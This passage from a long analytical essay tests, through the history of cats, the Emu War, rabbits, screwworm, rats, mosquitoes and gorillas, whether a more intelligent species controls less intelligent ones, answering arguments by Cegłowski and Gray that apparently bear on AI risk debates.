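But the researchers had already put all 22 cats in carriers and driven them to a clinic before any training. Nearly four hours of training per cat made the cats calmer on the journey, which is worthwhile, but it wasn't necessary for transporting them. All the cats had passed a behavioural assessment beforehand, so the trial is poor evidence about cats that fight.

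Owners can also give a cat a sedative before a vet visit. In *Do cats receiving pre-appointment trazodone experience less stress during veterinary visits?*, Shone (2025) reviewed two small trials of one such drug. In one trial, nine of ten cats showed signs of anxiety at the clinic after a placebo, and three of the same ten did after the drug. Shone rates the evidence as weak. Someone still has to get the cat to swallow the pill, but if the drug works, it does so without the cat learning or wanting anything.

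A cat can sometimes get what it wants by resisting. *Euthanasia of Cats by Australian Veterinarians* cites a survey of 277 owners in which almost a third said that seeing their cat's stress had put them off visiting the vet. These owners could still have forced the cat into the carrier, so this kind of resistance works only when the owner cares about the cat's distress.

### Cats that know they are being called

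Experiments in Japan suggest that a cat that ignores its owner's call has often recognised it. Saito and Shinozuka (2013), in *Vocal recognition of owners by domestic cats (Felis catus)*, played each of 20 cats recordings of three strangers calling its name, followed by one of its owner, who was out of sight. If a cat reacts less and less to a series of voices and then reacts strongly to the next one, it can tell that voice from the others. Fifteen cats reacted less and less to the strangers, and as a group these 15 reacted more strongly again when they heard their owners.

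In *Domestic cats (Felis catus) discriminate their names from other words*, Saito, Shinozuka and colleagues (2019) used the same method to test how cats respond to their names. In one experiment, each cat heard its owner say four ordinary nouns with the same length and accent as its name, and then the name. Eleven of 16 cats lost interest in the nouns, and nine of those 11 reacted more strongly to their names. When a stranger spoke instead, 20 cats lost interest in the nouns, and 13 of those reacted more strongly to their names.

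The cats reacted only slightly, mostly by turning their heads or moving their ears. Fewer than a tenth made a sound, moved their tails or went anywhere, whichever word they heard. Gizmodo's *Study backs up what owners already know* concluded from the earlier experiment that cats don't care, which goes too far. Nobody in these experiments asked the cats to do anything or offered them anything for coming, and Saito and colleagues suspect that cats react more in ordinary life, when a call may mean food or a trip to the vet.

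Household cats seem to learn the names of the cats they live with as well as their own. Takagi, Saito and colleagues (2022), in *Cats learn the names of their friend cats in their daily lives*, played household cats the name of a cat they lived with and then showed them a photograph. The cats looked longer when it showed a different housemate, as if they had expected the one whose name they had heard. Cats from "cat cafés", where visitors come to pet them, showed no such effect. The researchers kept 120 trials and discarded 69 because the cat paid no attention to the screen, and one cat completed only a single trial before it escaped and climbed out of reach.

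A newer experiment from Hungary, described in ELTE's *Dogs are more like toddlers than cats* (2026), tried to separate understanding from motivation. A pet's owner or a child's parent searched for a dishwashing sponge that the pet or child had seen someone hide. The adult complained of not finding it but never asked for help. More than three quarters of the dogs and toddlers indicated or fetched the sponge. The 22 cats watched as attentively as the others, according to Scientific American's *Cats help you only when there’s something in it for them*, but never went up to the sponge and rarely indicated where it was. When the experimenters hid the cat's own food or favourite toy instead, the cats approached and indicated it as often as dogs and children had.

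So the cats could follow what was going on. It is unclear whether they were helping in the last trial, because a cat staring at a hidden treat may simply want it.

These experiments support a narrower version of the first premise. Nobody has shown that cats obey in Weber's strict sense, in which the command itself is reason enough to act. The trainers in Colorado had to reward their cats. If "command" means getting a cat to act on cue, most cats can learn something easy in two weeks, but most will fail at something harder. An owner still cannot count on a particular cat to do a particular thing on a given day, which is all the cat argument requires.

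### What owners settle without asking

Before testing began, people had sterilised 171 of the 172 cats used by Kogan and colleagues, by the researchers in Vienna, and in the first two experiments by Saito and colleagues. The exception was a female among the 50 cats in the Saito experiments. Researchers choose healthy, manageable animals from homes and shelters, so this is not a guide to the rate among cats in general, but it indicates how routine the operation is for cats in human care.

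The cats in Colorado spent their two weeks in cages 89 centimetres wide, 69 deep and 74 high. The staff chose their meals, about 200 to 225 kilocalories a day, and decided when they came out. By the end, 27 of the 100 cats would reliably sit when told. Like Cegłowski's Hawking, the trainers had very little power to make a cat obey, but they and the shelter controlled where the cats lived, what they ate and whether they would ever have kittens.

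People have much less control over which cats breed with each other. Saito and colleagues write that natural rather than artificial selection domesticated cats, and 36 of the 50 cats in their first two experiments were mongrels. A Persian breeder chooses both parents, but most owners only prevent their own cat from breeding. If nearly all pets are sterile, many kittens must come from strays, farm cats and accidental litters, where people have the least control over the parents.

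People can also give a cat veterinary treatment or euthanize it without its agreement, whatever the cat does. An owner and a vet can decide to end a sick cat's life, and the cat can neither know what they have decided nor refuse it. Shelters may euthanize even healthy cats because they take in more than they can find homes for.

Owners give up part of this control when they let a cat outdoors, where it may fight, hunt, move in with a neighbour or not come back. If the cat returns, they can regain that control by keeping it indoors.

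### What cats get people to do

Cats also influence people. In *The cry embedded within the purr* (2009), McComb, Taylor and colleagues compared the purrs of cats that wanted food with their purrs at other times. Listeners heard both at the same volume, and even those who had never owned a cat judged the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant. These purrs contain a high-pitched element, similar to a cry or a meow, within the usual low rumble. When the researchers removed that element, listeners found the purrs much less urgent. The researchers suggest that the high-pitched element exploits mammals' sensitivity to the cries of their young.

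McComb began the work because her cat, Pepo, kept waking her in the mornings (Field, 2009, *Research reveals how cats purrfect the art of exploitation*). This kind of purring seems to develop mostly in cats that live one-to-one with an owner, while cats in busy households tend to meow. This suggests that each cat learns what works on the people it lives with. An owner who gets up to feed a purring cat rewards the purring, and the cat rewards the owner by stopping, so the conditioning that Gray recommended works in both directions.

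Meowing may also be an adaptation to people. Adult cats seldom meow at one another but often meow at humans. *Meows encode less individual information than purrs* found that the meows of domestic cats vary more than those of wild cats, which gives domestic cats more sounds to try on their owners.

By Dahl's definition, Pepo had power over McComb at dawn, because she got out of bed when she otherwise would not have. The extent of that power is less certain, since the experiments measured how urgent a purr sounded but did not count how often owners responded with food. An owner can also shut the bedroom door, buy an automatic feeder or choose not to have a cat. A cat can therefore change what its owner does, but only within limits the owner sets.

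### Who started it

The way cats came to live with people is a stronger argument on their side. On the usual account, wildcats moved in around early farming settlements to hunt the rodents that ate the grain, and people tolerated them. ELTE's researchers say that cats more or less "domesticated themselves". If so, the less intelligent species started the relationship and has benefited from it. LMU's *Later than expected* (2025) puts the world's cat population at around one billion.

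*The dispersal of domestic cats from North Africa to Europe* (De Martino, De Cupere and colleagues, 2025) found that domestic cats appear in Europe only from about 2,000 years ago, and that their closest wild relatives are in North Africa. Archaeologists had thought that farmers from the Near East brought domestic cats to Europe more than 6,000 years ago, because cat bones from that period carried a genetic lineage of the African wildcat, the ancestor of domestic cats. That evidence came from mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to offspring. The 2025 study also analysed the nuclear genomes of 70 ancient cats and 17 modern wildcats, and found that the early animals were European wildcats with some African wildcat ancestors.

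Joris Peters, one of the researchers, still thinks that cats approached people first. He told LMU that North African wildcats probably settled in grain-growing villages and ports, where they found rats, mice and fishing waste, and so got used to people. Genomes cannot show who approached whom, and De Martino and colleagues have not yet identified the North African population involved. But even if wildcats chose to live near people, the researchers think that sailors carried their descendants across the sea to Europe.

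In *The late arrival of domestic cats in China via the Silk Road*, Han, Hu and colleagues studied 22 bones of small cats from 14 archaeological sites. The early bones came from leopard cats, a separate species that lived around Chinese settlements from at least 5,400 years ago until about 150 CE. Leopard cats then disappear from the record, and the first known domestic cat appears around 730 CE. Leopard cats lived near people for thousands of years without becoming household cats, so living near humans was evidently not enough to secure a lasting place with them.

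None of this means that cats control people. Bertrand Russell defined power as the production of intended effects, and no wildcat intended to bring about a world with a billion cats, so that outcome was not an exercise of power, even though cats benefited. Owners can also end the arrangement much more easily than cats can. An owner can give a cat away, take it to a shelter or have a vet kill it, whereas a cat can only leave, and only if it is not kept indoors.

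Cats as a species depend less on people than an indoor cat does. *Free-Ranging Cat Predation on Wildlife in East Asia* estimates that there are 200 million pet cats, and Saito and colleagues put the number at over 600 million. If LMU's total is roughly right, hundreds of millions of cats have no owner by either estimate.

### Cats without owners

Feral cats, which live and breed in the wild, have helped drive many species to extinction, particularly on islands. Estimates of the damage are often imprecise. For Canada, *Free-Ranging Cat Predation on Wildlife in East Asia* quotes a range of 19 million to 197 million birds killed by free-ranging cats every year. Government campaigns to remove feral cats don't depend on the cats' obedience, so they directly test whether people can control the outcome without it.

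People have removed every cat from more than 80 islands, most of them small. Clearing Marion Island, a South African possession of about 290 square kilometres in the southern Indian Ocean, took 14 years. Weather station staff had brought five cats there in 1949 to deal with mice. By 1977 their descendants numbered around 3,400 and were killing hundreds of thousands of seabirds a year. That year scientists released a virus that causes feline distemper, which cut the population to about 600 within five years. Hunters then went out at night with lamps and shotguns, and later teams set traps and poison. They caught the last cats in 1991.

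Dirk Hartog Island, off Western Australia, is about twice the size. The state government began dropping poisoned bait from aircraft in 2014, put a fence across the island so its teams could clear one part at a time, and used traps and cameras to find the survivors. It declared the island free of cats in 2018.

People have had no comparable success on the Australian mainland. In 2015 the federal government set out to kill two million feral cats in five years. The population varies between roughly two million after drought and six million after good rain, and cats still live across almost the entire continent. Culling too few cats can even increase their number. The ecologist Billie Lazenby and colleagues trapped and killed cats at two forest sites in southern Tasmania, an island far too large to clear in this way. The number of cats they knew to be alive at the sites rose by between 75% and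 211%, probably because newcomers moved in once the dominant residents had gone.

The gap in intelligence between people and cats was the same on Dirk Hartog Island as it is in the Australian outback, so it cannot explain why the island campaign worked and the outback one did not. The island campaign worked largely because the sea kept new cats from replacing the dead. A fence can also keep new cats out on the mainland. At Newhaven in central Australia, the Australian Wildlife Conservancy, a private charity, enclosed about 94 square kilometres with 44 kilometres of fencing in 2018 and then removed the cats inside. Most of the continent has no such fences because they cost a lot to build and must stay intact for as long as people want to keep cats out.

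Other people also limit what a government can do. Marion Island had no pet cats when the virus was released there, but releasing such a virus near a city would put people's pets at risk. Poisoned bait is hard to use near houses for the same reason. New Zealand cleared cats from Little Barrier Island, a nature reserve of about 30 square kilometres, between 1977 and 1980. But Predator Free 2050, the government's 2016 plan to rid the whole country of rats, stoats and possums, did not include cats. The government did not announce until November 2025 that it would add feral cats, and the plan still exempts pets.

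## Emus, rabbits and other pests: losing an encounter and controlling the result

Cegłowski's emu example is harder to answer with the species reply than either of his cat examples, because the soldiers needed no cooperation from the birds and still failed. How much that failure matters depends on whether the aim is to win an encounter or to control the result over years. An encounter ends within a day or a season, but a pest keeps breeding after the hunters leave. Suppose people kill 90% of a population that can double every year, and then stop. The survivors make up the loss in about three years and four months. If people instead kill half the population every year, no single season looks like a victory, but the population doesn't grow.

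### The campaign of 1932

The historian Murray Johnson published the most authoritative account of the Emu War in the *Journal of Australian Studies* in 2006, and MeatEater's *The Great Emu War of 1932* retells it in detail. After the First World War, Australian governments settled former soldiers on farms, many of them on poor land in Western Australia. Wheat prices then collapsed in the Depression, and the federal government never paid the subsidies it had promised. Emus move from the dry interior towards the coast in search of food and water, and the new farms offered both. In late 1932 about 20,000 of them reached the wheat around Campion and Walgoolan, inland from Perth. They flattened the crop and broke fences, which let rabbits in. One field's yield fell from six bags an acre to two.

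The farmers remembered what machine guns could do and asked the defence minister, Sir George Pearce, for some. Pearce agreed without informing the Military Board. The farmers were to pay for the ammunition, and a cinematographer went along, so Johnson suspects that the government partly wanted to be seen doing something. According to Popular Science's *Emus once faced down the Australian army—and won*, Major G. P. W. Meredith commanded only a sergeant and a gunner, with two Lewis light machine guns and 10,000 rounds.

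The soldiers found 40 to 50 emus on their first morning, 2 November, but the birds were out of range. Settlers tried to drive them towards the guns, but the flock split up and ran. Two days later the soldiers hid near a dam and let about 1,000 emus come close before firing. The gun jammed after killing a dozen, and the others escaped. Meredith also tried mounting a gun on a truck, but the truck was too slow to catch the birds and shook too much for the gunner to aim.

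By 8 November the men had fired 2,500 rounds. Estimates of the emus killed ranged from 50 to the settlers' figure of 500, and Meredith reported about 200. Newspapers were mocking the operation, and Pearce withdrew the soldiers. Scientific American's *The Great Emu War* recounts that when a politician asked whether there would be a medal for the campaign, another replied that it should go to the emus, who had "won every round so far".

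The emus kept eating the wheat, the farmers complained again, and Meredith was back in the field on 13 November. The soldiers killed about 40 birds in two days and then very few, because the emus had become wary and often stayed just out of range. Drought eventually helped, since thirsty birds had to come to water. By 2 December the soldiers were killing about 100 a week.

When the campaign ended on 10 December, Meredith claimed 986 definite kills with 9,860 rounds, exactly ten rounds per bird. He added that another 2,500 birds had died of their wounds, though Johnson points out that nobody could have known how many were wounded. The total of 986 is suspicious because the ratio is so exact and because the number seems too high. Even at 100 a week for all four weeks of the second attempt, the soldiers would have killed 400, and adding the 300 that the army's base commander reported for the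 first attempt gives only 700. If Meredith's figure was right, his men killed about 5% of the emus that came to the district.

Johnson thinks the campaign probably made the crop losses worse, because every burst of fire sent the birds running through ripening wheat. But a local newspaper wrote in 1935 that the guns had saved what was left of the harvest. No one measured the crop with and without the shooting, so the disagreement can't be settled now.

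### How the talk departs from the record

In the text of his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski says the Australians deployed motorised units of troops in fast pickup trucks with machine guns on the back. According to the record, the operation involved three men and one failed experiment with a truck. He also describes it as an attempt to massacre the country's native emus, but the soldiers went to protect the wheat in one farming district until the harvest was in.

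These corrections weaken the example as Cegłowski uses it. He offers it as a case of people "using all their wiles and technology", but the Australian government sent only three soldiers, partly for publicity. Their mistakes were mostly elementary, such as expecting the birds to stay bunched together. Even so, the soldiers did badly, killing only 12 of the 1,000 emus they had in front of a machine gun.

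Cegłowski jokes that the emus used guerrilla tactics, as the ornithologist Dominic Serventy had before him. Some of the birds' behaviour did look organised, and one observer reported that each group had a tall lookout that stayed until the rest had fled. But frightened animals can scatter without a plan. The emus escaped because they could run at 50 kilometres an hour or more and keep running after being shot, so the episode shows how far speed and toughness can make up for a gap in intelligence.

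### Bounties, rifles and a fence

The farmers asked for soldiers again in 1934, 1943 and 1948, and the government refused each time. It relied instead on the bounty it had been paying for dead emus since 1923. In six months of 1934 hunters claimed 57,034 bounties. That is nearly 2,200 a week, or 22 times the machine-gunners' best rate, though the bounty covered a much larger area than Campion. The hunters had rifles, knew the country and were paid by results. Between 1945 and 1960 people killed another 284,704 emus in Western Australia.

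Whether this amounted to control depends on what the bounty was for. Garner Gore's *Looking back* (Australian Geographic, 2016) calls it the most effective measure, while Discover Wildlife's *Australian officials declared war on this giant bird after it destroyed crops* says it had little impact on emu populations. Both can be right. The later kills average about 18,000 a year, and Scientific American gives a national population of 600,000 to more than 700,000. If numbers were similar then, hunters in Western Australia were killing roughly 3% of the country's emus each year. Emus commonly lay between 5 and 15 eggs in a clutch, so they can easily replace a loss of that size.

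Fencing eventually protected the wheat without killing any birds directly. Western Australia had built three long fences between 1902 and 1907 to keep out rabbits. According to *State Barrier Fence*, a page by the state's agriculture department (DPIRD), officials realised how useful the fence was against emus as it became less important against rabbits. For a time people called it the Emu Fence. Popular Science reports that after decades of culls and bounties, the state spent £52,000 on 135 miles (217 kilometres) of fencing around the wheat-growing areas. The barrier is now about 1,350 kilometres long.

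The fence was severely tested in the winter of 1976. *Emus on the move* (Sexton, 1976) describes the largest emu migration of recent times, which came south-west out of the pastoral country in search of food. The fence stopped the birds at the edge of the wheatbelt just by staying up. By the middle of June an estimated 50,000 had gathered there, two and a half times as many as had defeated the machine-gunners.

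Staff must regularly inspect the whole fence and replace wires and posts to keep it standing. Large emu migrations come only about one year in seven, according to Australian Geographic's *Controversy over WA’s rabbit-proof fence plans*, so in most years the state pays for emu protection it doesn't use. Wild dogs are now the main reason to pay for the fence. The department is extending it around Esperance in the south-east to keep dogs away from livestock. In June 2026 the opposition complained that 136 kilometres were still unfinished, as ARR.News' *Nationals demand Labor Ag Minister finish the State Barrier Fence* (2026) reports, though nothing about dogs or emus explains the delay.

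### Emus on islands

By the time the soldiers went to Campion, people had already wiped out the emus of Tasmania and of King Island and Kangaroo Island, off the southern coast, all in the nineteenth century. The King Island birds were much smaller than mainland emus, and biologists long treated them as a separate species. Heupink, Huynen and Lambert (2011), in *Ancient DNA Suggests Dwarf and ‘Giant’ Emu Are Conspecific*, compared DNA from old bones with that of modern birds and found that the King Island sequences fell within the range of the mainland ones. The same species therefore met people on a small island and on a continent, which is close to a controlled comparison.

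An English survey in January 1802 described the woods of King Island as full of emus. Sealers had come for the elephant seals and also ate the emus. When the French naturalist François Péron visited that December, the sealers told him how they trained dogs to hunt the birds, and one man claimed to have killed at least 300. Péron was the last person to record descriptions of living King Island emus.

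The Tasmanian population was larger and lasted longer, though settlers reported it as rare by the 1830s. Guns alone were not much use against such a fast bird. Dogs, together with the burning and fencing of its habitat, seem to have caused the decline. In 1832 a Hobart newspaper compared the emu to the dodo and asked the government to protect it, perhaps by keeping a few pairs in an enclosure. The naturalist Ronald Gunn described a failed attempt to interest the lieutenant-governor. The last birds probably died in the mid-1800s, though later introductions from the mainland make the date uncertain.

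The sealers were a handful of men with dogs, far worse equipped than Meredith, but they wiped out King Island's emus without trying to. They succeeded where he failed because the emus could not leave the island and no others could walk in to replace the dead. The sea helps campaigns against feral cats on islands in the same way.

### What "the emus won" can mean

The farmers of 1932 certainly lost, since they wanted to save their wheat and the soldiers hardly helped. On Dahl's measure, which compares what happens with and without an action, the campaign had almost no power over emu numbers. The emus "won" only in the sense that their population was much the same afterwards and the soldiers left. They had no collective aim, and several hundred of them died.

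Humans have done better against emus over a century, though they haven't won a simple victory. A fence now keeps emus out of the wheatbelt, but environmental groups told Australian Geographic that thousands of migrating birds have massed along it, where they starved or people had to shoot them. Officials reclassified emus as vermin in 1922, ending their legal protection, and Australia has since restored it. The species is in a weak position because its protection can change with the price of wheat.

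Still, people have not decided how many emus there are. Ryeland, Derham and Spencer (2021), in *Past and future potential range changes*, modelled where emus live on the mainland and found that rainfall was the main factor. Adding land use and other non-climatic variables did not improve the predictions. People have more effect locally. Emus were common along much of the south-eastern coast in the early twentieth century but are now scarce there, and New South Wales lists its one remaining coastal population as endangered. The climate there is now marginal for the birds, and introduced foxes and pigs may add to the danger.

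The second premise of the species reply is that people decide the fates of species they cannot command. If "decide" means setting their numbers, the premise is therefore false of mainland emus. The weaker claim about dominance is true, but mostly because it requires so little: only that emus depend on people far more than people depend on emus. Nothing emus do has ever threatened human numbers. Emus are still abundant in large part because few people had a reason to want them gone once the fence was up.

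### Rabbits

Gray answered the emu example in MIRI's reply by claiming that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive party. Australians have been fighting rabbits for more than 160 years, which is long enough to test that claim. The rabbits that spread across the country came on the clipper *Lightning* in 1859, and Thomas Austin, a landowner, released them near Geelong in Victoria. *History of the state vermin barrier fences* (Crawford, 1969) reports that they had reached pest proportions within three years.

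The colonies first tried to stop the rabbits with wire netting. In the 1880s they netted 300 miles (about 480 kilometres) of the border between New South Wales and South Australia, and part of the Queensland border. *Rabbit proof fence*, from South Australia's primary industries department (PIRSA), attributes the failure of these efforts mostly to administrative wrangling, remoteness and poor materials. In 1887 New South Wales offered £25,000 for a biological method of exterminating rabbits. Louis Pasteur sent a team to test chicken cholera, but nobody won the prize. Western Australia then built its own fences, but rabbits were west of the first one before the builders finished it.

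Biological control finally worked in 1950, when government scientists released the myxoma virus, which causes the disease myxomatosis and spreads through biting insects. It killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. By rough estimates, the national population fell from about 600 million to 100 million within two years. If the contest had ended in 1952, it would have clearly illustrated Gray's point.

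Both the virus and the rabbits then evolved. Mosquitoes carried the virus between rabbits, and a strain that killed within days left them little time to pick it up. Milder strains therefore spread better and soon became the most common. The few rabbits that survived infection passed their resistance on to their offspring. Researchers tested this by catching young wild rabbits each year and infecting them in the laboratory with a standard strain. The strain killed about 90% of them before the population had been through an epidemic and about 25% after seven epidemics.

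Rabbit numbers climbed back to perhaps 300 million by the early 1990s. Scientists were testing a second virus, rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, on an island off South Australia when it escaped to the mainland in 1995. It killed more than nine in ten rabbits in some dry areas and far fewer in wetter ones. Two more strains have since reached Australia's rabbits, only one of them through a deliberate release, and the country still has roughly 200 million rabbits.

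Whether people beat the rabbits depends on what counts as winning. Australia has tried and failed to eradicate them for over a century and a half. But the population is perhaps a third of what it was in 1950, and economists have estimated that the two viruses were worth about A$70 billion to farmers over 60 years. Gray's claim also joins intelligence and adaptiveness, but the rabbits were adaptive without being clever. A high death rate, some inherited variation and several litters a year were enough for them to become resistant, without any understanding of what was killing them. Resistance built up in less than a decade, whereas people took 45 years to get a second virus into the field, and its release was accidental.

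### Screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of cattle, deer, pets and sometimes people. The maggots eat living flesh and can kill a grown cow in a week or two. The American entomologist Edward Knipling noticed that the female usually mates only once. If she mates with a sterile male, none of her eggs hatch. Workers can therefore rear enormous numbers of flies, sterilise them with radiation and release them from aircraft.

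Knipling's arithmetic shows why releasing sterile males can wipe out a species when shooting usually can't. Suppose a region has a million wild females and a million wild males, each generation normally just replaces itself, and people release two million sterile males every generation.

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males per wild male | Females that mate with a wild male |
|---|---|---|---|
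| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 333,333 |
| 2 | 333,333 | 6 | 47,619 |
| 3 | 47,619 | 42 | 1,107 |
| 4 | 1,107 | about 1,800 | fewer than 1 |

The same two million flies have a greater effect in each generation, because they have fewer rivals. Hunting goes the other way. As the animals become scarce, each one takes longer to find, so the last few can cost more than all the rest. (Real screwworm populations can grow between generations and new flies can arrive from outside, so actual programmes need more sterile males than this.)

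The method cleared the Caribbean island of Curaçao in 1954. The United States declared itself free of resident screwworms in 1966, but they returned in 1972, with about 95,000 cases. The last outbreak of that period ended in 1982. Mexico followed in 1991 and Panama in 2006. After that, a plant in Panama released sterile flies every week over the land bridge to Colombia to stop South American flies from moving north. The barrier cost around US$15 million a year and saved American livestock producers an estimated $900 million.

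The barrier against screwworm failed in 2023, when Panama recorded more than 6,500 cases, up from about 25 a year. Mexico confirmed its first new case in November 2024, and in September 2025 it found one less than 70 miles (113 kilometres) from Texas. Officials blamed illegal cattle movements, among other things. The plant in Panama could make about 100 million sterile flies a week. A larger plant in southern Mexico, which could make 500 million, had closed in 2012 because it no longer seemed necessary. In August 2025 the United States announced that it would spend up to $750 million on a new plant in Texas, as much as the barrier would have cost over 50 years.

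No one has shown that the flies that broke through had evolved any defence. People still knew how to eradicate them as well as ever, and by 2025 they had more than 70 years of experience. But their capacity to act on that knowledge had shrunk, because it is easy to cut funding for controlling a pest that nobody has seen for a generation.

### Rats

People's methods against rats have improved, as Gray pointed out, but some rats have become resistant to the poisons. Warfarin, which stops blood from clotting, came into use around 1950. It had a great advantage over older poisons because it kills after several days, so rats don't learn to connect the bait with the illness. By 1958, a farm in Scotland had rats that warfarin did not kill. Chemists developed stronger compounds in the 1970s, and some rats now resist a few of those too.

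On remote islands, the stronger poisons have been enough to eradicate rats. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters dropped about 300 tonnes of bait on the rat-infested parts of South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic. The work covered about 1,000 square kilometres and cost around £10 million. Searchers found no rats afterwards, and the South Georgia Heritage Trust declared the island rat-free in 2018. Alberta, a landlocked Canadian province, has kept rats from settling since the 1950s by patrolling a strip along its eastern border and destroying any infestation it finds. The Rocky Mountains and cold, thinly populated country protect most of its other sides.

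Rats are much harder to control in cities, because people's food waste feeds them. Researchers who compared records from 16 cities, most of them American, reported in 2025 that rat sightings had risen significantly in 11 and fallen in three. Sightings rose faster in cities that had warmed more and in those with denser populations. To reduce its rat population, a city would have to keep food waste in closed containers on every street permanently, a method that is well understood but tedious and expensive.

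Fear of the consequences is a plausible reason not to use the rat-killing bioweapon Gray imagined. A disease released against city rats could spread to other rodents and the animals that eat them, and nobody could recall it. Gray's belief that people could probably make such a weapon is a guess. Myxomatosis at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but enough survived to rebuild the population. A weapon against rats would face the same problem, since rats breed just as fast and live almost everywhere people do.

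### Mosquitoes

Mosquitoes are a better example for Gray of what technology might do. Since he wrote about males that father only sons, researchers have concentrated on gene drives. An ordinary gene on one chromosome of a pair goes to about half of the offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. The drive can spread through a population even if it harms its carriers.

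In 2018 a team at Imperial College London built a gene drive that disrupts a gene called *doublesex* in *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main carriers of malaria in Africa. Females with two disrupted copies can't bite or lay eggs. In cages of several hundred mosquitoes, the drive spread until no eggs were left and the populations collapsed, within 7 to 11 generations. The team targeted a stretch of DNA that barely varies between mosquitoes, so that most mutations blocking the drive would also damage the insect. It found no resistance in those cages, but a wild population has many millions of mosquitoes, so there are far more chances for a mutation that blocks the drive without damaging the insect.

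By the end of 2025, nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild. The research consortium Target Malaria had been working towards it in Burkina Faso with modified mosquitoes that carried no drive, beginning with sterile males in 2019. In August 2025 the country's government ordered it to stop. Critics there had objected to the foreign funding and the risk of irreversible effects. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, so holding back can also do harm.

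People have often beaten malaria without getting rid of the mosquitoes. The United States eliminated it by 1951 with drainage, window screens, medicine and the insecticide DDT, and it still has *Anopheles* mosquitoes. Mosquitoes pick up the parasite by biting infected people, and too few people were infected to keep it spreading. As with the emus and the fence, the species survived but the harm largely stopped. The World Health Organization tried to repeat this across much of the world from 1955, but gave up the goal of global eradication in 1969, as mosquitoes resisted DDT and donors tired of the expense.

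### Could not, or would not pay

It is fair to say that people could have won the Emu War if they had tried harder. Australia had far more than three soldiers, and within two years hunters were killing thousands of emus in a single month. But the same claim could be used to excuse any defeat, so making it for other failures on this list requires some evidence that a bigger effort would have worked, such as a success against the same species on a similar scale.

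For rabbits, that evidence comes only from islands. Macquarie Island, halfway between Tasmania and Antarctica, covers 128 square kilometres. Australia cleared it of rabbits, rats and mice between 2011 and 2014, using poison, the haemorrhagic virus and trained dogs, for about A$25 million. At the same price per square kilometre, clearing the mainland would cost around A$1.5 trillion, over half of what the country produces in a year. The real cost might be lower because mainland rabbits are patchier, or higher because they live among farms, towns and native animals, where helicopters cannot spread poison. At that price, being unwilling to pay for eradication is nearly the same as being unable to achieve it.

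Knowledge can make pests cheaper to control. A virus that spreads by itself reached rabbits that no number of trappers could have, and releasing sterile flies cleared screwworms from half a continent. The record supports this part of Gray's claim best. Fast breeding makes control more expensive because the work has to be repeated sooner, and so does resistance, which can make an old method nearly useless. Gene drives might be cheap enough to change this balance for mosquitoes, but getting permission to use them has been as much of an obstacle as money.

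Repeated encounters therefore favour the more intelligent side only if it keeps trying, a condition that Gray leaves out. Western Australia spent decades on culls and bounties before it paid for the fencing around its wheat-growing areas, which worked better than the machine guns had. People learned how to eradicate screwworms and then gave up most of the means of doing so to save a few million dollars a year.

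## Gorillas, wolves and ecosystems: outcomes people chose and outcomes they merely caused

People do not decide the fate of mainland emus if "decide" means setting their numbers. The second premise of the species reply may hold better for other animals. Bostrom and Stuart Russell both used gorillas as their example, and people have deliberately wiped out wolves and brought them back.

People choose an outcome if they aim at it and their actions bring it about. If they were aiming at something else, the outcome is a side effect, whether or not they foresaw it. A falling population does not by itself show that anyone chose the decline. People also sometimes aim at an outcome and fail to get it. Bertrand Russell defined power as the production of intended effects, so under his definition only a chosen outcome is an exercise of power.

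### How many gorillas there are

There are two species of gorilla, western and eastern, and each has two subspecies.

| Subspecies | Where it lives | Latest estimate | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland | Six countries in western equatorial Africa | About 362,000 in 2013 | Falling by 2.7% a year between 2005 and 2013 |
| Cross River | The border of Nigeria and Cameroon | 200 to 300 | Probably falling |
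| Grauer's | Eastern Democratic Republic of Congo | Fewer than 7,000 | Down by about 60% in 20 years |
| Mountain | The Virunga volcanoes, and Bwindi in Uganda | 1,063 | Rising |

Almost 99% of gorillas are western lowland gorillas. *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues, 2018) estimated their number from the nests they build to sleep in, because shy animals are hard to count in thick forest. Field teams spent 61,000 person-days at 59 sites between 2003 and 2013. A statistical model then estimated the density of gorillas elsewhere from factors such as tree height and distance to a road. The estimated total was 361,919, with a 95% confidence interval from about 303,000 to 460,000. If the decline has continued at the same rate, about 250,000 are left, but that is a projection.

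Estimates can also rise without any growth in the population. Wildlife Conservation Society's *New Study Offers Hope for Critically Endangered Gorillas* raised the figure for Grauer's gorillas from 3,800 to 6,800 because survey teams had reached previously inaccessible forests. The fall of about 60% comes from Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), which summarises an assessment for the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), the body that keeps the Red List of threatened species.

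The count of mountain gorillas combines a 2015 census in the Virungas with a 2018 census in Bwindi. Researchers have since finished another census, and a Ugandan official said the preliminary data show growth, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

### Why most gorillas are in decline

The three greatest threats to western lowland gorillas are hunting, disease and damage to their forests. Killing one is illegal wherever they live, so no government has chosen their decline, but governments have largely failed to enforce these laws. Strindberg and colleagues found that the presence of wildlife guards predicted gorilla density better than anything else they measured. Density fell closer to roads at sites without guards, but rose slightly at sites with them. However, 59% of western lowland gorillas live in unguarded areas.

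A hunter who shoots a gorilla for its meat intends its death, so he has exercised power over it in Bertrand Russell's sense. He does not intend the species to disappear, which would put him out of business, but he may help to bring that about because prices rise as gorillas become scarce. The last few animals of a pest species cost the most to kill and earn the hunter nothing extra, whereas the higher price of a gorilla can pay for the longer search. Mongabay's *World Gorilla Day* (2025) reports that, according to one trader in south-eastern Nigeria, a visitor to the main markets there could get 50 to 100 ape heads.

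Disease accounts for part of the decline. In *New Population Estimate for Western Lowland Gorillas*, Williamson, Strindberg and Maisels cite research that attributed the deaths of 5,000 gorillas to a single outbreak of Ebola. People did not intend those deaths and, as far as anyone knows, did not cause them. But hunting makes it harder for a population to recover from an outbreak, because gorillas breed slowly. Gabon lost half its gorillas between 1983 and 2000, according to the Red List entry by Maisels, Strindberg and colleagues (2018).

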